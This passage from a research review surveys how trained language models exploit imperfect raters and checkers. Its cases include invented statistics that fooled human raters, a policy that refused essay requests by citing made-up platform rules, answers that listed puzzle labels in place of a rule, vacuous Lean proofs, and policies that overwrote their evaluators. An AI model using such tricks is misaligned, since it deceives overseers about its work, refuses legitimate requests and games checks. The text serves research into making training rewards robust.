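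| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Raters' false-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question.

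The raters worked just as hard on the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for the reading answers and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones. The error rate rose for more than 70% of raters in each case, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a barely statistically significant increase (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which points to errors in the reward as the cause.

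The raters' comments and the models' answers suggest how the models misled people. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but raters found it more convincing after training. Before, it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. One trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also argued for one answer throughout, while the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

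Wen and colleagues also tried to detect such behaviour with a tool that reads a model's internal activity. The tool had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this study. Training may have shaped the style of the answers without producing anything like a plan to mislead, though the tool could also have failed for reasons unrelated to this.

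### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result. The reward models for the reading questions received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. They could score an argument on whether it sounded right, but could not compare it with the passage.

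The policy also had limited information, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86–88% of them insufficient. When they reran the training with the general reward, the policy ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time.

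In the original run with the general reward, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would give. The policy could do little to raise p, and a reward model without the passage could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so t − f was close to zero. Arguing better was almost the only way to get more reward. The formula for the gain fits the human ratings fairly well. With half of the answers wrong and a false-positive rate 23.5 points higher, the formula gives a rise in approval of about 12 points, and the actual rise was 9.4 points.

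Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up by giving both models the whole passage, switching to a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and having it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the new policy and instructions but took the full passages away again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the choice of model or instructions.

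Wen and colleagues told the critics that they withheld the information by design, because real raters often can't check a long text and the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. The critics replied that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. The defence is partly convincing for the reward model, since a rater without the source is an extreme case of one who can't check it, but it doesn't explain why the policy also lacked the passage. A policy that can't find the right answer has no honest way to improve, and developers would normally try to avoid training one.

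The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. It also doesn't test a policy that knows more than its raters, because the people judging the reading answers had the full passage and the policy didn't. But the human ratings are still valid. Arguments optimized to satisfy a reward model that lacked the passage also persuaded people who had it. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after their repairs, 28% of the total, had become more convincing.

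These criticisms apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. But a reward for passing the two easiest tests explains why wrong programs passed the raters' own tests, and a length limit does not. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task.

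*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found that ratings and misleading language rose together after RLHF. The share of answers rated five, the top score, rose to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means creating a false impression with true statements. These results measure misleading language rather than raters' mistakes, so they don't establish that the language caused the higher ratings.

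### Rubrics in medicine and science

A developer who can't write a test for good medical advice can still write a *rubric*, a list of what good advice should contain. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Breaking the judgment into small steps should make it easier.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on medical and scientific questions. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the second score. On answers Qwen gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones,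 while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

To see what training was teaching, the researchers compared the policy's answers to the same 300 questions every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous comparison. The *exploitation rate* is

**weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.**

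If the training judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count toward the 39.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the judge isn't fooled more often. Suppose the policy earns 60 new credits fairly and 40 by mistake, a rate of 40%. If it later earns only 20 fairly and still 40 by mistake, the rate rises to 67%. This may explain part of the increase under the weak judge, because the panel's scores levelled off there. But the weak judge's own scores kept rising, so mistaken credits must have been accumulating.

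A separate test, HealthBench, uses rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, much like the 7-billion-parameter policy's rate.

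### How the judges went wrong

The researchers collected 53,447 mistaken credits and had language models sort them by cause. Three kinds of failure were about equally common. To see how they differ, suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and a criterion requires the answer both to recommend calling a doctor today and to explain why fever is dangerous at this age.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion** (36% of cases). The answer recommends calling a doctor today but gives no reason, and the judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
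- **Treating something implied as stated** (35%). The answer explains that fever can be serious in young babies. The judge infers the advice to call a doctor, which the answer never gives.
- **Imprecise matching** (29%). The answer suggests raising the fever at the next check-up, and the judge accepts this because it also concerns fever and doctors.

A policy can produce all three by mentioning many relevant subjects without being precise about any. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The policy learned to write more answers of the kind these judges already misread, and doesn't seem to have discovered one especially effective trick.

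### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one removed most of the mistaken credits, but it didn't make the answers good. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. When the panel's three models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer for 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%.

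On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid, including false statements. Facts that belong in an answer are easier to list than every falsehood or digression that doesn't. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims. The policy that padded its explanations of security decisions had responded to the same kind of reward.

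The size of the preference partly reflects the instructions, which told judges without a rubric to pay special attention to facts and to rank a short accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The study also ran each combination of judge and subject only once. Even so, the training judge could have applied every criterion perfectly and still rewarded padding, because its criteria covered only part of what makes an answer good.

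### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold standard", so a good answer was by definition one it scored highly on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, to reproduce its scores. Some scored answers immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The researchers used these smaller judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

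| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge (maximum 100) | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 8B, reasoning it learned without the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rises |

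Judges without reasoning gave the familiar result, in which the policies eventually earned almost full marks from the judge they trained on while their scores from the reference judge kept falling. A larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. With copied reasoning, both scores rose. Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers didn't reliably predict which judges would work. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics failed, even though it agreed with the reference more closely than either of the two judges that seemed to work.

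When one user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the best-scoring policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, replied that platform rules forbade it to write any text. It added a line marking the end of the response and a note saying the response had correctly refused the request. It then made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

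The reference judge gave such answers high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times, sometimes adding warnings about this trick, but the judge still missed it. GPT-4.1, which served as the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, shared this weakness. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark. This policy inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

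Small judges that learned from the reference judge's reasoning may have copied its blind spots, so a policy trained against one of them was in effect also trained against the reference. This would explain why judges that learned to reason without the reference's reasoning didn't produce policies that fooled it. It can't be the whole explanation, because none of the training judges had learned from GPT-4.1. The reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a study that stopped at step 600 could have missed the strategy.

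### Judging the reference judge

Any study that measures quality with a stronger judge has this problem. If a judge's error is its score minus the true quality, then

**training score − reference score = training judge's error − reference judge's error.**

The gap between the two judges' scores reflects only the difference between their errors, because the answer's true quality cancels out. Suppose a useless answer deserves 0, the training judge gives it 9 and the reference judge gives it 8.5. The gap is half a point, although the training judge has overrated the answer by nine points. A large gap is evidence that at least one judge is wrong, but a small gap may mean either that both are right or that the same trick has fooled both.

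This affects the two halves of Mahmoud and colleagues' result differently. The growing gap under the weak judge is hard to dismiss, since three models from different companies all rejected the mistaken credits. The steady rate under the strong judge is less reassuring, because that judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also accepted the made-up refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment. HealthBench doesn't remove this doubt, because the study used another model, GPT-4.1, to grade it. Nothing suggests that the medical policies used such a crude trick, but the scores alone couldn't rule out a subtler one.

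A panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each fooled by 10% of bad answers, all three are fooled by one in a thousand when their errors are independent, but by one in ten when they share the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading judge models together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

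Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results support ranking the strong judge above the weak one, but they don't show that the panel is better than the strong judge it was supposed to check. Disagreement among the experts also limits how high any judge can score.

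Those verdicts also concerned answers from older GPT-4 models, not answers that training had shaped to please a judge. A judge's accuracy can change with the answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge that at first rejected 68% of wrong answers, but only 17% when the wrong answers came from a stronger model.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, collect the answers it writes, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward never indicated that training should stop. But the measure can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover.

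A better safeguard is to check answers against information that the training rater lacked. Wen and colleagues had the answer key and the full set of program tests. For Liu and colleagues, reading the answers was enough, because a person can see at once that a refusal is not an essay. Reading would have been a much weaker safeguard in the earlier experiment, where invented statistics and tangled programs fooled careful readers.

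### Which studies isolate checking difficulty?

To show that harder checking causes more exploitation, an experiment has to vary how well the rater can check while keeping the task and the policy the same. The studies approximate this design in different ways.

| Comparison | What changes | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, before and after training | The policy | Answer key or full tests |
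| Chandna and colleagues, cut and full passages | What both the reward model and the policy can see | Answer key |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak and strong judge | The judge | Panel of three models |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine and science | The questions and rubrics | Panel of three models |
| Liu and colleagues, short and long reasoning | The judge's effort | One reference model |

The comparison between weak and strong judges is the best controlled, because all four main runs used the same training settings and only the judge differed within each field. As far as the panel can be trusted, this comparison supports the claim that a judge's ability to check answers affects how much a policy exploits it.

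The comparison between medicine and science points in the same direction but is only a correlation. The weak judge agreed with the panel less often in science, and exploitation started at 63% there, compared with 39% in medicine. The questions and rubrics also differed, and either might explain the gap. The reading and programming tasks in the 2024 study differ in even more ways, so we can learn little about checking difficulty from the sizes of their effects.

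Liu and colleagues varied something close to checking effort. Their judges wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens of reasoning before giving a score. According to the reference model, the policies exploited the judge with the shortest reasoning most severely. The policies that the reference model scored highest had trained against the judge with the longest reasoning, but the policy that wrote fake refusals had also trained against a judge of that kind. The experiment varied the right thing, but the reference model used to measure the results failed as a judge.

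The answer key in the reading task avoids that failure, but Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy may have improved because the policy could find the answer, because the reward model could check it, or both. Giving the policy the full passage in every run and withholding it only from the reward model would separate these effects. People could then judge the remaining wrong answers, as they did in the original study.

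## Are errors in mathematics and code rarely exploited?

The judges in those experiments accepted bad answers partly because of how the policies had written them. A confident tone or a list of extra facts doesn't affect a program that compares a number with an answer key, so people often expect little exploitation in verifiable domains. Gupta and Joshi describe two strong versions of this claim. One earlier survey presents training with automatic checkers as effectively eliminating reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Another paper calls exact answer matching unhackable.

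The gain from dressing up wrong answers, (1 − p)(m − f), is zero when the checker rejects every wrong answer. If the answer to a question is 52, a typical checker extracts the final number from the policy's output, puts it in a standard form and compares it with 52. A policy that answers 51 fails whether it writes one line or three pages of derivation, so m and f are both zero, and so is the gain, however hard the question is. A working proof checker has the same effect, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In both cases, the policy can earn more reward only by being right more often.

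### Answer checkers mostly reject right answers

Real answer checkers make mistakes, but mostly by rejecting correct answers, which is less dangerous than accepting wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the key, and it agreed closely with two people on a smaller sample. The researchers then tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and also on a collection of questions from physics, finance and other subjects.

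*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right. *Recall*, which is t in the formula, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, other subjects | Recall, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

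In one case, a checker rejected the answer 45° because the key expressed it as π/4 radians. In another, the key used a standard symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, while the model had written out the equivalent formula.

Precision also depends on how often the policy is right. If two-thirds of the answers are right, a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 mean that the checker accepts just under 2% of wrong answers. If the policy were right only a tenth of the time, the same checker would have a precision of about 0.85. Very high precision on a strong model's answers is therefore good evidence that f is low, but it doesn't guarantee that nearly every rewarded answer will be right early in training.

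False negatives are safer than false positives because they reduce a policy's reward, so the policy can often learn to avoid them, as policies did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. If a checker rejects 45° but accepts π/4, training makes π/4 more common, but the policy still has to find the correct angle.

These errors still make training less effective. Huang and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, once with the Hugging Face checker alone and once with a small language model that rechecked the answers it rejected. Rechecking raised the policy's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. In the broader collection, where the rules missed more than half of the right answers, a similar setup with another judge raised the score on a science test from 41.4 to 45.0.

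Rule-based checkers also produce a few false positives. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. The error is systematic, but exploiting it gains a policy little, because finding a number that close to the correct answer is usually nearly as hard as finding the answer itself.

### The same questions with a different checker

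Replacing some of the rules with a language model can make exploitation possible again, even in mathematics. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge to recognise more correct answers, which made it more accurate on the sampled answers. When they used it in training, its scores agreed with GPT-4o's for about 450 steps. The judge's scores then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. In the run with only rules, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

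Both runs used the same questions and answer key, so the subject matter did not protect the judge from being exploited. When the researchers tested the judge on answers with no content, such as lone symbols, it accepted 29.5% of them. On a question that a policy gets right one time in ten, such an answer could earn about three times as much reward on average as an honest attempt.

Before fine-tuning, the judge had accepted 23.6% of the same empty answers, yet the policy did not exploit this weakness during training. The researchers suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to do so. The absence of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the original judge was safe.

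### Test suites with gaps

A test suite can accept wrong answers even if it contains no language model, because it tries a program on only some of the inputs the program should handle. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and a program sorts the list and returns the second number from the top. For 3, 8, 5 it correctly returns 5, but for 8, 8, 5 it returns 8 instead of 5. If none of the tests contains a repeated number, the program passes them all.

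In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training teaches a policy to exploit such gaps. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same tasks. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the MBPP tests as the reward in five runs and the MBPP+ tests in five others, with everything else kept the same.

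Zhang decided in advance how to judge the result. On tasks outside the training set, the original tests had to lower the policy's score by less than 1.5 percentage points compared with the extra tests, and the share of false positives among rewarded programs could not rise during training.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the runs with the original tests than in the runs with extra tests. On 292 new tasks, scored with extra tests, the policies trained on extra tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both sets of policies improved on the starting model. If anything, the scoring favoured the policies trained on extra tests, which makes the small difference more convincing.

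The higher training reward came from easier tests, not from growing exploitation. In the first quarter of training, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference within the range of chance. Zhang also ran two other models, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, for 800 steps and found no growth in exploitation. The evidence from the smaller model is weak, because its runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

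Some of these false positives were not really wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 from the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% contained real mistakes. Others failed because an extra test was faulty or used an input that the task didn't allow, or because they ran into a time limit.

### Why the policy did not exploit the gaps

Wrong programs did earn reward in this experiment. Training compares several programs for the same task. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests.

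A likely reason this had so little effect is that the gaps had little in common. Failing to handle repeated numbers may pass the tests for one task, but it doesn't help on a task about dates. In the arithmetic experiments, the word "python" made any wrong answer pass, but the policy had no equivalent here. In the formula, f was high on tasks with gaps, but the policy had no general way to disguise errors that would make m much higher.

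Zhang's other results fit this explanation. On the task with the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on one that passed the tests. On 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang checked, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the false positives of untrained models as among those of trained models. Before training, Zhang measured how often each task's original tests accepted programs that failed the extra tests. This rate predicted which tasks would later give the most mistaken reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

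The original tests also rejected many wrong programs, so J, which measures how well a checker separates right answers from wrong ones, was still positive. When a right program and a wrong one both passed, they earned the same reward. The policy could therefore keep improving, and the reward did not favor the wrong program.

Zhang studied small models on short tasks, and says the findings don't rule out exploitation by larger models or in longer training. Even in this experiment, the average may hide some harm. On new tasks with known gaps, the main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests than after training on the extra ones. But one of the other models did 1.4 points better after training on the original tests, so the apparent harm could be chance.

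### One trick for every puzzle

A policy gains much more from a gap when one trick works on every task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied such a gap in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the labels.

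A model can satisfy this checker by listing the eastbound trains by name. To detect such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Some models gave lists that looked like rules, such as that a train goes east if it has any of several named cars.

The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles. "Effort" means the amount of reasoning that the model's setting allowed.

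| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Puzzles passed only by listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

The researchers found no listing in models that, as far as they knew, had not been trained with automatic checkers. The models differ in other ways too, and companies don't publish all the details of their training, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

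A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects first. With the simple checker, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but the score on renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap between them was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The run with the renaming checker showed no such gap. The experiment covered one model and one kind of puzzle, but only the checker differed between the two runs.

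The formula explains why this checker was more exploitable than Zhang's test suites. Listing the names makes m close to 1 on every puzzle, while an ordinary wrong rule usually fails. On hard puzzles, 1 − p is also large. The policy can use the trick without discovering anything, because the question supplies the labels.

### When software tests are the judge

Changes to real software are harder to test than short functions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. A model changes a project's code to fix a problem, and tests determine whether the change works.

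Gupta and Joshi describe an independent 2026 audit by Rajan, which looked for wrong changes that would pass these tests. An automated attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on its first attempt, and for 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a deliberate search can find, not how often a policy would find the gap during ordinary training.

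OpenAI's own audit, from February 2026, examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. The rate across all 500 problems is probably lower, because the audit focused on these frequently failed ones. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Software tests are therefore less reassuring than rule-based mathematics checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers.

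The evidence a checker relies on can also leave gaps. Some code checkers run only tests that the policy can see, or accept a program's printed output as evidence that it works. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that such checkers can reward code that doesn't do the required task.

Cheating can also make test results hard to interpret. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. These estimates come from an evaluation, so they don't establish that training rewarded the same behaviour.

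### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs avoid the problem of untested inputs, because a proof about every whole number covers all of them. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, a program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement. But someone first has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation means the same thing.

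Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for errors in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, containing about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the computer proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Neither number is a count of distinct faulty problems, because many versions overlap and one problem can produce several warnings. Some warnings are also false alarms. When a language model reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, it removed about a third of them.

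Some faults come from Lean's rules for arithmetic. Subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This makes it false that (a − b) + b always equals a for natural numbers in Lean, even though the statement looks obvious, because (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3. Other translations leave out an important condition or part of the question, and some contain contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy can prove a theorem with contradictory assumptions without doing the intended mathematics.

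A false statement acts like a false negative, because it has no valid proof and even excellent mathematics earns no reward. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. Of the corrected versions, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

A proof of a formal statement that is weaker than the intended problem is like a false positive. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124, one of the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

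A policy can exploit weak statements more easily if it writes them itself. On a fixed benchmark, it has to prove the statements it is given, so a weak one resembles a gap in one of Zhang's test suites. If the policy also translates the problems into formal statements, it can make any of them easier by leaving out a condition. Gupta and Joshi report that a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them has a precision of 84.5%, well below the figures for rule-based mathematics checkers.

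Reviewing the statements helps, but reviewers miss some faults. In *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, three wrong statements passed several rounds of AI review before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a formal statement seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but a later review found that its assumptions contradicted each other. The researchers then added an automatic check for empty theorems of this kind.

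Formal checks can't always establish that a theorem is about the right thing. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) planted errors in formal proofs about games. Its Lean procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate check found all six theorems that were only vacuously true. Neither caught any of the six theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of a game.

Proof software can also have bugs. In older versions of Lean, a bug made some proofs appear complete without the usual check by the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it appeared in at least three proofs claimed by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. But a few proofs are too little evidence for a claim about every loophole, and Zhang's policies left many gaps unexploited.

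### What makes a checker hard to exploit?

The claim that errors are rarely exploited is right about many rule-based answer checkers, but it is too broad for mathematics and code as a whole. Exploitation is less likely when the checker tests the goal itself, it covers every relevant case, its formal statement matches what people intended, and the policy cannot alter it. Each of these properties is a matter of degree.

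An answer key tests the goal itself if people want only the answer. If they also want valid reasoning, the answer is a proxy, something the checker measures in place of the real goal. How good a proxy it is depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess. A guess is right half the time on yes-or-no questions if the two answers are equally common, but only once in a thousand if the answer could equally be any whole number from 0 to 999. The train puzzles used a poor proxy, because a list of names can reproduce the labels without explaining them.

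More tests usually improve coverage but rarely make it complete. Suppose a wrong program fails on 2% of inputs, and a checker chooses test inputs independently at random. The program has about a 94% chance of passing three tests and a 12% chance of passing 105. If it fails on only one input in 10,000, it still has about a 99% chance of passing 105 tests. A valid proof, by contrast, covers all the inputs in its statement.

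A checker can cover every case and still test for the wrong thing. Suppose a company asks for a program that gives customers a discount when they spend more than £100, but the formal statement says "at least £100". A program that satisfies the statement for every purchase would still give the wrong price to someone who spends exactly £100. People can reduce this risk by comparing the formal statement with examples, but they have to think of the right ones, such as a purchase of exactly £100.

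The risk of exploitation also depends on what the policy can access. A policy that can edit files may be able to change the tests or the program that scores it, while one that only submits a number has little opportunity to alter the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite its evaluator. By the end, one model was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put loopholes within reach of 12 models playing text-based games. The models exploited them in an average of 17.2% of trials, and in separate tests harder games generally led to more exploitation. METR also reported in 2026 that AI agents had acted outside a test, apparently to learn about its scorer.

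The table compares some typical checkers on these four properties.

| Checker | Tests the goal itself? | Covers every case? | Matches the intention? | Can the policy alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key for a calculation | Yes, if only the answer matters | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| Three tests for a short function | Partly | No | Usually | Depends on access |
| Label checker for train puzzles | No | Only the trains shown | Partly | Rarely |
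| Lean proof of a given statement | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes | Not always | Rarely |
| Software tests that the policy can edit | Only while they are unchanged | No | Not always | Yes |

Strength in one property doesn't make up for a serious weakness in another. Even a perfect proof checker can be exploited if the policy can choose a trivial theorem to prove, as can a thousand good tests if the policy can delete them. A task can also become harder to check when people want more from the result. A program can check a student's answer to an integral almost perfectly, but if the student asks for an explanation that will help with the next integral, the program can check only the final answer.

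## Does exploitation grow as models outgrow their raters?

An answer key works equally well on strong and weak models' answers, but people and judge models may do worse on a stronger policy's answers because those can be harder to judge. As policies improve, the capability gap between them and their raters widens unless the raters improve too. Greater skill has two opposing effects on exploitation, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily make it worse.

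### Fewer mistakes, better disguised

The gain is (1 − p)(m − f). A stronger policy is right more often, which raises p and leaves fewer mistakes to disguise, but it may also disguise those mistakes better, which raises m − f. The numbers below are invented.

| Policy | p | m − f | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Stronger, on a task it often fails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Stronger, on a task it rarely fails | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

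Whether greater skill makes misleading the rater more rewarding depends on the task. In both of the last two rows, the stronger policy is three times as good at disguising mistakes. The gain rises by about 70% where the policy still gets four answers in ten wrong, but falls by more than half where it gets only one in ten wrong. In the latter case, m − f would have to reach 0.7 to bring the gain back to 0.07.

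A small gain can still be a large part of the reward that remains. If the policy corrected every mistake instead of disguising it, its reward would rise by (1 − p)(t − f), where t is the rate at which right answers pass. Both gains contain the factor 1 − p, so disguise earns a fixed share of what perfect accuracy would earn:

**(m − f) ÷ (t − f).**

If t − f is 0.6 throughout, that share is one sixth for the weaker policy and one half for the stronger one on both tasks. The stronger policy may have little left to gain, but it can get half of that gain without correcting anything.

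### Mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's answers without an answer key. All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong.

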